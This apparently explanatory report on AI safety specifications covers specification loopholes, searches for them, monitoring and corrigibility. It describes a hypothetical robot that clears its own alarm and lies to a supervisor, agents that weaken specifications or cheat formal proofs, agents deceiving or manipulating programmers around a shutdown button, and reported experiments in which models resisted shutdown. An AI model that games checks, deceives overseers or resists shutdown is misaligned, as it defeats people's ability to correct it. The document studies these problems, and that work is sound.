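Reviewers of a machine's draft also miss the questions that come up during writing. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several programs use at once. Before anyone can prove that it works, somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations nothing may interrupt. An engineer writing the specification has to stop at each of these questions, but a language model chooses an answer and leaves the reader no sign that there was a choice. If developers also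 reward the model for completing proofs, the reward favors answers that make the proof easy.

Asking about examples should work best for short lists of prohibitions, because the software can cover every clause in an afternoon. A language model drafted the formulas in He and colleagues' *Soteria*, and people corrected them. The formulas are lists of about this length, but one still accepted the wrong compensation for a delayed flight. A single question about such a flight would probably have exposed the mistake.

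## Searching for behaviour that satisfies the text and defeats the intent

Asking the site manager about examples exposes a mistake only if somebody thinks of the right example, which is usually the one the specification's author overlooked. Some researchers therefore use machines to search for behaviour that satisfies the specification but that nobody would want.

### What an optimiser does with a leftover error

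Suppose a warehouse uses version (c) of the loading-bay rule, and a robot that acts partly at random sends itself a clearance message during one alarm in 10,000. At one alarm a day, the site manager would see this about once in 27 years. If the robot learns by trial and error over 100,000 simulated alarms, it will send the message about ten times early on. Each time, it will get into the bay and collect its reward for deliveries sooner, which makes it a little more likely to send the message at the next alarm. By the end of training, it may do so at every alarm.

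With an optimiser, whether using a loophole brings a reward therefore matters more than how often the loophole turns up by accident. In an extreme case, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot drives everything missing from its objective to the lowest possible value.

A determined search can also find loopholes that years of ordinary use have missed. The Rust compiler contains a checker meant to enforce the language's guarantee against memory errors. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is safe, and Claude instead found dozens of counterexamples. One is a five-line program that reads memory it has already freed, yet the checker accepts it. The flaw had been in the compiler for more than seven years. The same project found more than 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they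 run in the kernel. That verifier is probably the closest thing in wide use to the gatekeeper that Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

### Agents that meet the criterion and miss the point

Agents also find loopholes without being asked to look for them. The airline agent that upgraded a booking in order to cancel it did so to help a customer. In *Specula*, an agent made its model fit the recorded runs by loosening the model. In an early draft of Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline, the verifier accepted a component that returned 0 for every input, because its postcondition required only that the result not be negative. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) uses the term "formal proof cheating" for another variant, in which an AI gets a proof accepted by altering the axioms or definitions.

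An agent that writes the program, the specification and the proof can make its work easier by weakening the specification. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, proposes automatic checks that run before a human reviewer sees the text:

- Software must produce a valid input for which the program gives an acceptable output. This catches conditions that no input can meet, like the theorem about a whole number *x* with 3ˣ = 5.
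- Software plants bugs in the program, and the proof must fail for every one. If the specification requires only a result that isn't negative, a planted bug that returns 7 gets through and exposes the weakness.
- A separate agent, working from the English request, writes examples of inputs and outputs, and the specification must imply them.

Only the last of the three checks refers to what somebody asked for. It can't help if the English request leaves out the same case, as the loading-bay rule does.

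### Searching and amending at the loading bay

The search becomes a way of improving a specification if people repeat it:

1. Start with the specification and a world model, which lists what the system can do and what can happen around it.
2. Have software generate behaviour that satisfies the specification.
3. Rank the results by how harmful or unusual they look.
4. Show the top few to a person who knows what the specification is for.
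5. If that person objects, amend the specification or the world model, and search again.

For temporal formulas, a model checker can do the second step. The author describes a suspicious behaviour, such as "the robot is in the bay within ten steps of an alarm", and the checker tries to prove that no run satisfies both this description and the formula. If such a run exists, the checker returns it as a counterexample. To rank the runs, software can compare each one with recordings of normal work. If no supervisor has ever cleared an alarm in under two minutes, a run in which the alarm is cleared after one step ranks near the top.

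The table shows how this might go at the loading bay.

| Round | Formula | Behaviour the software finds | What the site manager answers | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a) | The alarm sounds at step 3 and the robot drives in at step 4 | That is forbidden | Replace (a) with (c) |
| 2 | (c) | The alarm sounds while the robot is in the bay, clearance comes at the same step, and the robot carries on working | Nobody can give clearance that fast | Add everything that can send a clearance signal to the world model |
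| 3 | (c) | The alarm sounds at step 3, the robot sends the clearance message at step 4 and drives in at step 5 | That is forbidden | Count only clearance that a supervisor gives by turning a key |
| 4 | (c), with the key | The robot tells the supervisor that the alarm was a test, the supervisor turns the key, and the robot drives in | That is forbidden | Still to be decided |

The second round works because, if the robot is in the bay when the alarm sounds, (c) is satisfied only if clearance comes at that same step. The site manager will find instant clearance absurd and ask who sent it. To answer, the author has to list everything that can make *clear* true, including the robot.

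The fourth round appears only if the world model includes messages between the robot and the supervisor. It is hard to fix because if the author forbids the robot from contacting the supervisor during an alarm, the robot can't report that somebody is trapped in the bay.

To find out whether a formula is too strict, software also has to look for ordinary behaviour that the formula rejects, such as a recording in which the robot leaves promptly when the alarm sounds. A search through accepted behaviour won't reveal this kind of mistake.

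Amendments can introduce mistakes too. Suppose the author gives the robot time to leave by starting its duty five steps after the alarm, with the formula G(alarm → XXXXX(¬bay W clear)), where X means "at the next step". Software can compare this formula with (c), just as it compares two authors' formulas, and might return a trace where the alarm sounds at step 3, clearance comes at step 5 and the robot drives in at step 12. Version (c) accepts this trace, but the new formula rejects it because a clearance before step 8 doesn't count. If the author compares the old and new formulas after every amendment, the site manager can object to such a change before anyone trains a robot on it.

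### Tools that test specifications of programs

Researchers have built more of these tools for programs than for robots. Goldweber and colleagues used *IronSpec* to find ten bugs in the specifications of six verified systems. One of its three methods automatically flags any output that the specification does not constrain. In another, people write small proofs about particular cases, such as a proof that a sorting specification rejects an empty list as the sorted version of 1, 6, 7, 2. If the proof fails, either the specification is too weak or the verifier needs more help.

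The third method, mutation, makes small changes to the specification. Suppose a specification requires a program to send each customer at most one refund, and the program always sends exactly one. *IronSpec* might change "at most one" to "exactly one" and find that the original proof still holds. The program therefore does more than the specification requires, because the specification would also allow a program that sends no refunds. A person then has to decide whether such a program would be acceptable. Often it would be, since good specifications leave some freedom on purpose. The method also misses mistakes that the program shares with the specification.

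The systems included an Amazon encryption library and a verified file server. Goldweber and colleagues mention a verified blockchain contract, run by Notional Finance, whose specification was partly vacuous. People had inspected it and missed a flaw that allowed somebody to spend the same money twice.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, change the program instead. Their software looks for a second program that meets the same specification but gives a different output for some input. If it finds one, anyone can run both programs and see the difference. In one benchmark task, a program must calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. The benchmark labelled the specification as strong, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the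 original program returns 462 and the second program returns 0.

*DafnyCert* can also prove that a specification allows only one output for each input. It takes two hypothetical runs of the program on the same input and tries to prove, from the specification alone, that their outputs must be equal. Ammann wants this uniqueness for an AI's solutions.

Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 185 specifications that human annotators had judged to capture the task, and found that 19 of them, about 10 percent, allow more than one output. That matches the share of weak specifications that Proofs and Intuitions reported for published benchmarks. Labels on machine-written specifications were much less reliable. In the simplest files of a second benchmark, 70 percent of the specifications labelled strong were weak.

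The uniqueness test suits tasks with one right answer. The loading-bay rule should allow many behaviours, and every version of it does, so the test would classify every version as weak.

Another approach is to collect wrong answers and see whether the specification accepts any of them. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,006 programming-competition problems. They had a language model write plausible but flawed programs, made small automatic changes to a correct program, and altered correct outputs directly. This typically gave about 2,600 wrong outputs per problem. Their tool, Post2Exe, turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on those outputs. It could convert 85 percent of the postconditions, and people reviewed the others.

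The check exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, about 6 percent of the collection, although experts had already reviewed the specifications. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number is absent, but the postcondition accepted −9 and −8. Reviewers may have missed this because no person would give that answer. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) runs similar tests on both input and output conditions, and looks for conditions that are too strict as well as too loose.

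Post2Exe works because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. For a competition problem, they can learn this from a correct program, but for the loading bay, only the site manager can provide that knowledge.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Anthropic's study of logic bugs, published in December 2026, tested how well a model can find violations of a rule that nobody has stated. It used 21 known bugs in open-source software, nine of them in the database SQLite and the others in programs that handle images or compressed files. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty code and required it to submit an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently. In some trials, they also gave it the rule that the code broke.

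| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code for flaws | 11 | 20 |
| Trying to prove the code correct in ordinary language | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, in which software works out which inputs lead down each path | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 that the model suspected |
| Fuzzing, in which software tries many inputs | 0 | 1 |

A model that knew the rule could find almost every violation, but without the rule it found about half at best. Most of the difficulty was therefore in working out what the code was supposed to do. The methods that relied most on trying inputs did worst, probably because logic bugs rarely make a program crash.

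It is better for a site manager to tell the searching model in plain English what the rule is for, including that a person must decide when the bay is safe, than to give it only the formula. The model can then look for behaviour that satisfies the formula but defeats that purpose. It may do less well with an unexplained objective than with code, because code contains names and comments that hint at its purpose, and a short formula contains almost none.

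### What a search misses

Somebody has to recognise bad behaviour when the search produces it. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer what popular Python packages should do and then look for inputs on which they did something else. The agent wrote 984 bug reports. The researchers checked 50 of them and found that 56 percent described real bugs. They then had a model score all the reports, and 86 percent of the top-scoring ones were real. Ranking therefore saves people a lot of time, but a harmful run that looks ordinary may rank too low for anyone to read it.

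In one case, the agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day that isn't a Sunday. The maintainers answered that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code rests on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide what the right rule is. A reviewer who knew less about calendars might have approved a change that made the function wrong.

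The search also covers only behaviour that the world model can express. If the model represents the alarm as an event the robot cannot affect, no run will show the robot muffling it, even though muffling the alarm satisfies (c). A verifier that uses the same model has the same gap, so a proof and a search that finds nothing may agree only because both leave out the same behaviour.

Searching the real system as well as the model helps with this. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a researcher ran random inputs through a verified version of the compression software zlib. jmason.ie (2026) lists two bugs that were found. One allowed an attacker to stop the program from working, because nobody had written a specification for that part. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed to be correct. Random testing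 and Claude both had great difficulty finding any other errors in the verified code.

The deployed system may also search harder than the people who tested its specification. Suppose a loophole turns up in one attempt in 100 million. A million attempts have a 1 percent chance of finding it, and a billion attempts by a fleet of robots will almost certainly find it. Skill also matters. On Anthropic's 21 bugs, without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one by reading the code, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. These bugs were public, so newer models may have read about some of them in training, but each model still had to produce an input that triggered the bug.

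An AI that is more capable than any available searcher may find loopholes that the search missed, so the search gives only a minimum number. People can reduce this problem by searching with their strongest model, telling it the specification's purpose in English, and deploying a weaker model. This gives up some capability, and it works only if they can trust the stronger model to report what it finds.

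### Whether the number of loopholes falls

The loop is worth running only if the specification improves from round to round. VeriContest's 60 incomplete postconditions show that one round of testing finds mistakes, but a single total can't show a trend. Researchers would need to record how many new loopholes a person confirms in each round, using the same searcher and the same amount of computing each time. Otherwise the count might fall because they searched less.

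Suppose successive rounds of searching find 16, 8, 4 and 2 loopholes. If the halving continues, further rounds should find about two more in total. If each round instead keeps finding 16, the amendments are creating loopholes as fast as they remove them. If each amendment introduces 0.3 new loopholes on average, removing ten original loopholes takes about 14 amendments. If each introduces one or more on average, the process never finishes. Researchers should therefore count the original loopholes separately from those introduced by amendments.

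A falling count can also mean that the searcher cannot find the loopholes that remain. If Anthropic's researchers had used only Claude Sonnet 4.5, repaired the single bug it found and searched again, the count would probably have dropped to zero with 20 bugs left. The most convincing test would be to keep a stronger searcher in reserve and use it only once, on the finished specification. If it found almost nothing, that would be good evidence that the amendments had removed the loopholes, including those the first searcher could not find.

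Researchers could also plant mistakes in a correct specification, as Hickey suggests doing with programs, and measure what share the loop finds. The result would probably overstate how well the loop works, because whoever plants a mistake has already thought of it. To include mistakes that nobody thought of, they could run the loop on the original versions of old specifications whose flaws were discovered only in use, with a searcher that has never read about those flaws.

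## Whether mistakes can be corrected after deployment

Even a thorough search leaves some mistakes in a specification. Almost no software is right the first time, so developers watch what goes wrong and release new versions. AI companies do the same. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), they usually correct major problems in a model's behaviour before release and patch rarer ones afterwards, and this has largely worked. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, because training had given too much weight to users' approval. Users complained, and the company withdrew the update within days.

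Others answer that some mistakes do damage nobody can undo, or damage nobody notices, and that a capable system may resist correction. For a correction to work, four things have to be true:

- The mistake shows itself in something that people see.
- It shows itself before it does irreversible harm.
- Somebody has the authority and the means to change the specification.
- The system does not act to prevent the change.

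Nobody has to think about the system's resistance when updating a payroll program. The other three conditions can fail for any software.

### Requirements discovered in flight

*Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, by Robyn Lutz and Inés Carmen Mikulski, examines how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory corrected spacecraft already in space. Operators there file a report whenever a spacecraft behaves unexpectedly, even if its software met its requirements. Lutz and Mikulski studied 189 of the most critical reports, from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. Of these, 44 concerned the software on board. Engineers corrected only the code in 15 cases and the design in nine. In 11 cases they had to add a new requirement.

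All 11 post-launch requirements changes that Lutz and Mikulski examined filled a gap, and none replaced a wrong requirement. Seven dealt with rare events, such as drifting debris that stopped a spacecraft from working out its position. The other four made up for hardware that had failed or fallen short, such as a solar panel that did not unfold. Lutz and Mikulski found it hard to see how better work on the requirements before launch could have prevented these changes. Reviewers also miss omissions more often than other mistakes.

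Testing does not seem to catch all omissions. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that 46 of the 218 software problems found while testing two Mars rovers, or 21 percent, came from missing or incomplete requirements. In flight, the share was 11 of 44, or 25 percent. The comparison is rough because the testing figures include minor problems, while the flight figures include only critical ones.

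Operators usually had time to react. Lutz and Mikulski report in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* that only 18 percent of the 199 critical anomalies in a wider set happened during a dangerous phase such as launch or landing. In six cases, the spacecraft's own protective software responded, for example by switching to a safe mode, and engineers wrote the missing requirement afterwards. The loading-bay robot has no such mode if the alarm sounds while it is inside.

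But JPL lost two of the seven spacecraft at Mars. Investigators concluded that the software of one, Mars Polar Lander, had probably registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as touchdown and cut the engines while the lander was still in the air. The software requirements did not mention that jolt. The omission resembles the one in version (c) of the loading-bay rule, and its effect appeared only once.

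The studies also cover only behaviour that surprised somebody, so they would miss a warehouse robot that clears itself and leaves nothing unusual in the log. Unlike a spacecraft, a robot gains from looking normal if it earns more reward when nobody intervenes.

### Code that nobody could change in time

The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, raised about $150 million in the spring of 2016. Its terms gave the published code precedence over any description in English, so the code was in effect the specification. When investors left, the code sent their money before it reduced their balance. A program that received the money could therefore withdraw the same amount many times before the balance changed.

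Developers had publicly warned about this kind of flaw, and some were working on a repair, but replacing the code required a two-week vote by the investors. On 17 June someone used the flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million.

The investors were lucky that another rule locked the money for several weeks. In that time, most of the Ethereum community agreed to alter the blockchain to return the money to them. A minority refused and kept the old version running as a separate currency.

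The fund's code was deliberately hard to change, since investors would not have trusted managers who could rewrite the rules overnight. A safety specification that several countries rely on would face the same conflict, because making it harder for one party to weaken the text would also delay repairs. JPL could correct its spacecraft because one organisation controlled them, but its engineers still left one critical problem unfixed because of cost and schedule. A developer that has published a model's weights can't correct the copies other people hold.

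### Monitors, fallbacks and expiry dates

Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring an AI system while it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate. Suppose the model of the hot-water tank allows at most 1 litre a second to flow out. If a leak makes the tank lose 3 litres a second, the monitor detects the difference and disables the AI. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so in their self-driving car example a simpler backup has to take over and bring the car to a safe state. The backup has its own, smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the road.

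A monitor of this kind finds mistakes in the world model but not in the specification. If the model correctly includes the robot's ability to send a clearance message, a robot that clears itself does just what the model predicts, and the monitor raises no alarm. To find mistakes in the specification, people need something more like JPL's reports, in which anyone can describe what surprised them. A night guard's report that clearance came very quickly would be useful even if no rule had been broken.

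Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the developers verify it again. A proof about a short period is easier to produce, and the guarantee is stronger because the world model has fewer chances to be wrong. But many short periods in a row carry the same risk as one long run, unless people correct the model between periods using what they have learned.

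An expiry date makes correction easier because the robot stops if nobody acts, so the site manager doesn't have to argue for stopping it. But a robot that passed verification against (c) in January will pass again in February if the text of (c) is the same. And where stopping is dangerous, as in a power grid, operators will be under pressure to renew.

### The off-switch game

A system that optimises an objective may have a reason to resist correction, because correction will probably make it do worse by its present objective. If the site manager replaced the clearance message with a key, the robot would make fewer deliveries, so a robot scored on deliveries would do better by preventing the change.

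*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot can act at once, bypassing the switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it isn't sure whether the action will.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. If it turns itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for a person who knows whether the action is good or bad, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6. The table adds a more confident robot and a person who chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time.

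| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Turn itself off | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.845 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The uncertain robot should wait unless the person errs more than 43 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, that limit falls to 9.5 percent. A certain robot gains nothing by waiting for a person who never errs, and loses by waiting for anyone else. A designer who gives a system a complete objective as the last word on what people want puts it in the same position as the certain robot. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

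Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't make a robot as uncertain as they like, because a robot that is too uncertain would keep waiting for approval or choose badly. In their simulations, the value lost to this uncertainty grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

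### When the uncertainty is wrong

In the game, the robot has the right beliefs about what the person might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programmer gets those beliefs wrong. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the person knows. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

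The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. One time in 20, the person loses 50 as a result, an average loss of 2.5. They gain at most 2 in the other cases, so they would be better off without the robot. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot calculates that obeying would mean losing 54. A mistake in its prior beliefs could have the same effect.

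If the designers hard-code obedience instead, the person can order the safe action and switch off any robot that does something else, which is worth 0.9 on average. The benefit disappears if the faulty robot can find a route on which the switch doesn't work. Still, for the same reason that short specifications are preferable, Carey would rather depend on one small, verified shutdown module than on an entire reward function and set of beliefs being free of errors.

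A robot may also be uncertain about the wrong things. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would welcome a correction about the colour but has no reason to accept one about the paperclips. Even an AI that is uncertain about the right question may stop deferring once it has learned all it can from watching people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, since a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide.

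The person may also know less than the system. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant asked to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version its code works with. The four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
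|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, because the worst result is then −1. So an assistant with exactly the user's goals should sometimes act without asking. Garber and colleagues also proved that giving the user more information can make the best assistant defer less, although an assistant can always defer to a user who knows everything it knows. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent learning a person's preferences will shut down appropriately only under several assumptions, including that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

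### Building a system that accepts correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. Such a system should let its programmers change it or shut it down, not deceive them, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and make sure any new systems it builds are also corrigible.

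A shutdown button is one attempt to make an AI system partly correctable after deployment. The agent pursues its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and gets a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 and there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will press. The agent can cut that chance to 10 percent by deceiving the programmers, but the effort reduces the value of the normal goal to 9. Deception then benefits the agent if the reward for shutting down is below 7.75. If the agent can instead use the same effort to frighten the programmers, so that they press with 90 percent probability, it benefits from doing so if the reward is above 10.25.

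Any reward between those values is safe, but the range narrows as the agent loses less by manipulation. If it loses nothing, only a reward of exactly 10 works. Carey adds that even this reward fails if the agent gains a little by taking the button apart, for instance by reusing its components.

A designer could add penalties for deception and for blocking the off switch. Soares and colleagues object that the system would then search for ways to influence people that don't meet the written definition of deception. Each penalty is also another clause that the designer can get wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines a working off switch as one where the system ends up off whenever it waits for a person's reply and the person replies "off". The switch would still meet this definition if the system had talked the person out of using it, so a designer also needs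 a definition of truthfulness, which the paper treats separately.

Hudson's method tries to remove the reason for resisting updates. It first gives the system an effortless way to refuse them, so the system never gains by putting effort into preventing them. It then rewards each action as if the system had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Suppose a robot's expected reward is 10 for driving straight to its target and refusing to shut down, 9 for taking a detour to disable the shutdown signal, and 5 for driving straight there and obeying the signal. Under the new reward, driving straight there and obeying earns 10 plus the bonus, which is the most the robot can get. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the system performs as well as before. The method worked in small simulated worlds, and a version that used only prompts made language models much less likely to hide their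 reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down. But the method doesn't discourage blocking updates when doing so takes no effort, and somebody still has to define which channel counts as a legitimate source of updates.

How urgent this is depends on whether real systems resist correction. Thorstad (2026) reviews the evidence in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* and is sceptical. In the most thorough experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in the three models they tested if the instruction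 also explained how to shut down.

Thorstad points out that none of these models was doing anything harmful, and that a system with many goals may value people's welfare more than its own survival. Those are fair objections to predicting catastrophe. But the experiment still shows why specification authors should make priorities clear. The models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, and nobody had made it clear enough which came first.

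### What each correction costs

Until recently, changing a verified system could take a lot of work. When the seL4 team added a feature that affected less than 5 percent of the kernel's code, they needed about a person-year to repair the proof. Machines that can verify more than 100 libraries in a few weeks should remove most of that work.

Amendments also introduce mistakes. In two of Lutz and Mikulski's 44 cases, engineers had to repair an earlier faulty patch. In 2011, Zuoning Yin and colleagues found that 15 to 24 percent of the fixes they sampled from four large operating systems were wrong. Even at that rate, amendments to a specification would remove mistakes faster than they added them, provided people also notice the new mistakes.

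A new proof catches only some mistakes in amendments. If an amendment accidentally makes the loading-bay rule too strict, the robot's software may no longer satisfy it, in which case the proof fails. If the amendment accidentally makes the rule too loose, any software that satisfied the old rule also satisfies the new one, so the proof succeeds and gives no warning. The author can guard against this by keeping every trace the site manager has judged and checking each new formula against all of them. That would catch an amendment that reopened an old loophole, but not one that opened a new kind of loophole.

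If machines wrote the proofs, a company could amend its specification every day, but a person would still have to read each amendment and decide whether it matches what people want. This review would become the slowest step, and a company in a hurry would be most tempted to skip it.
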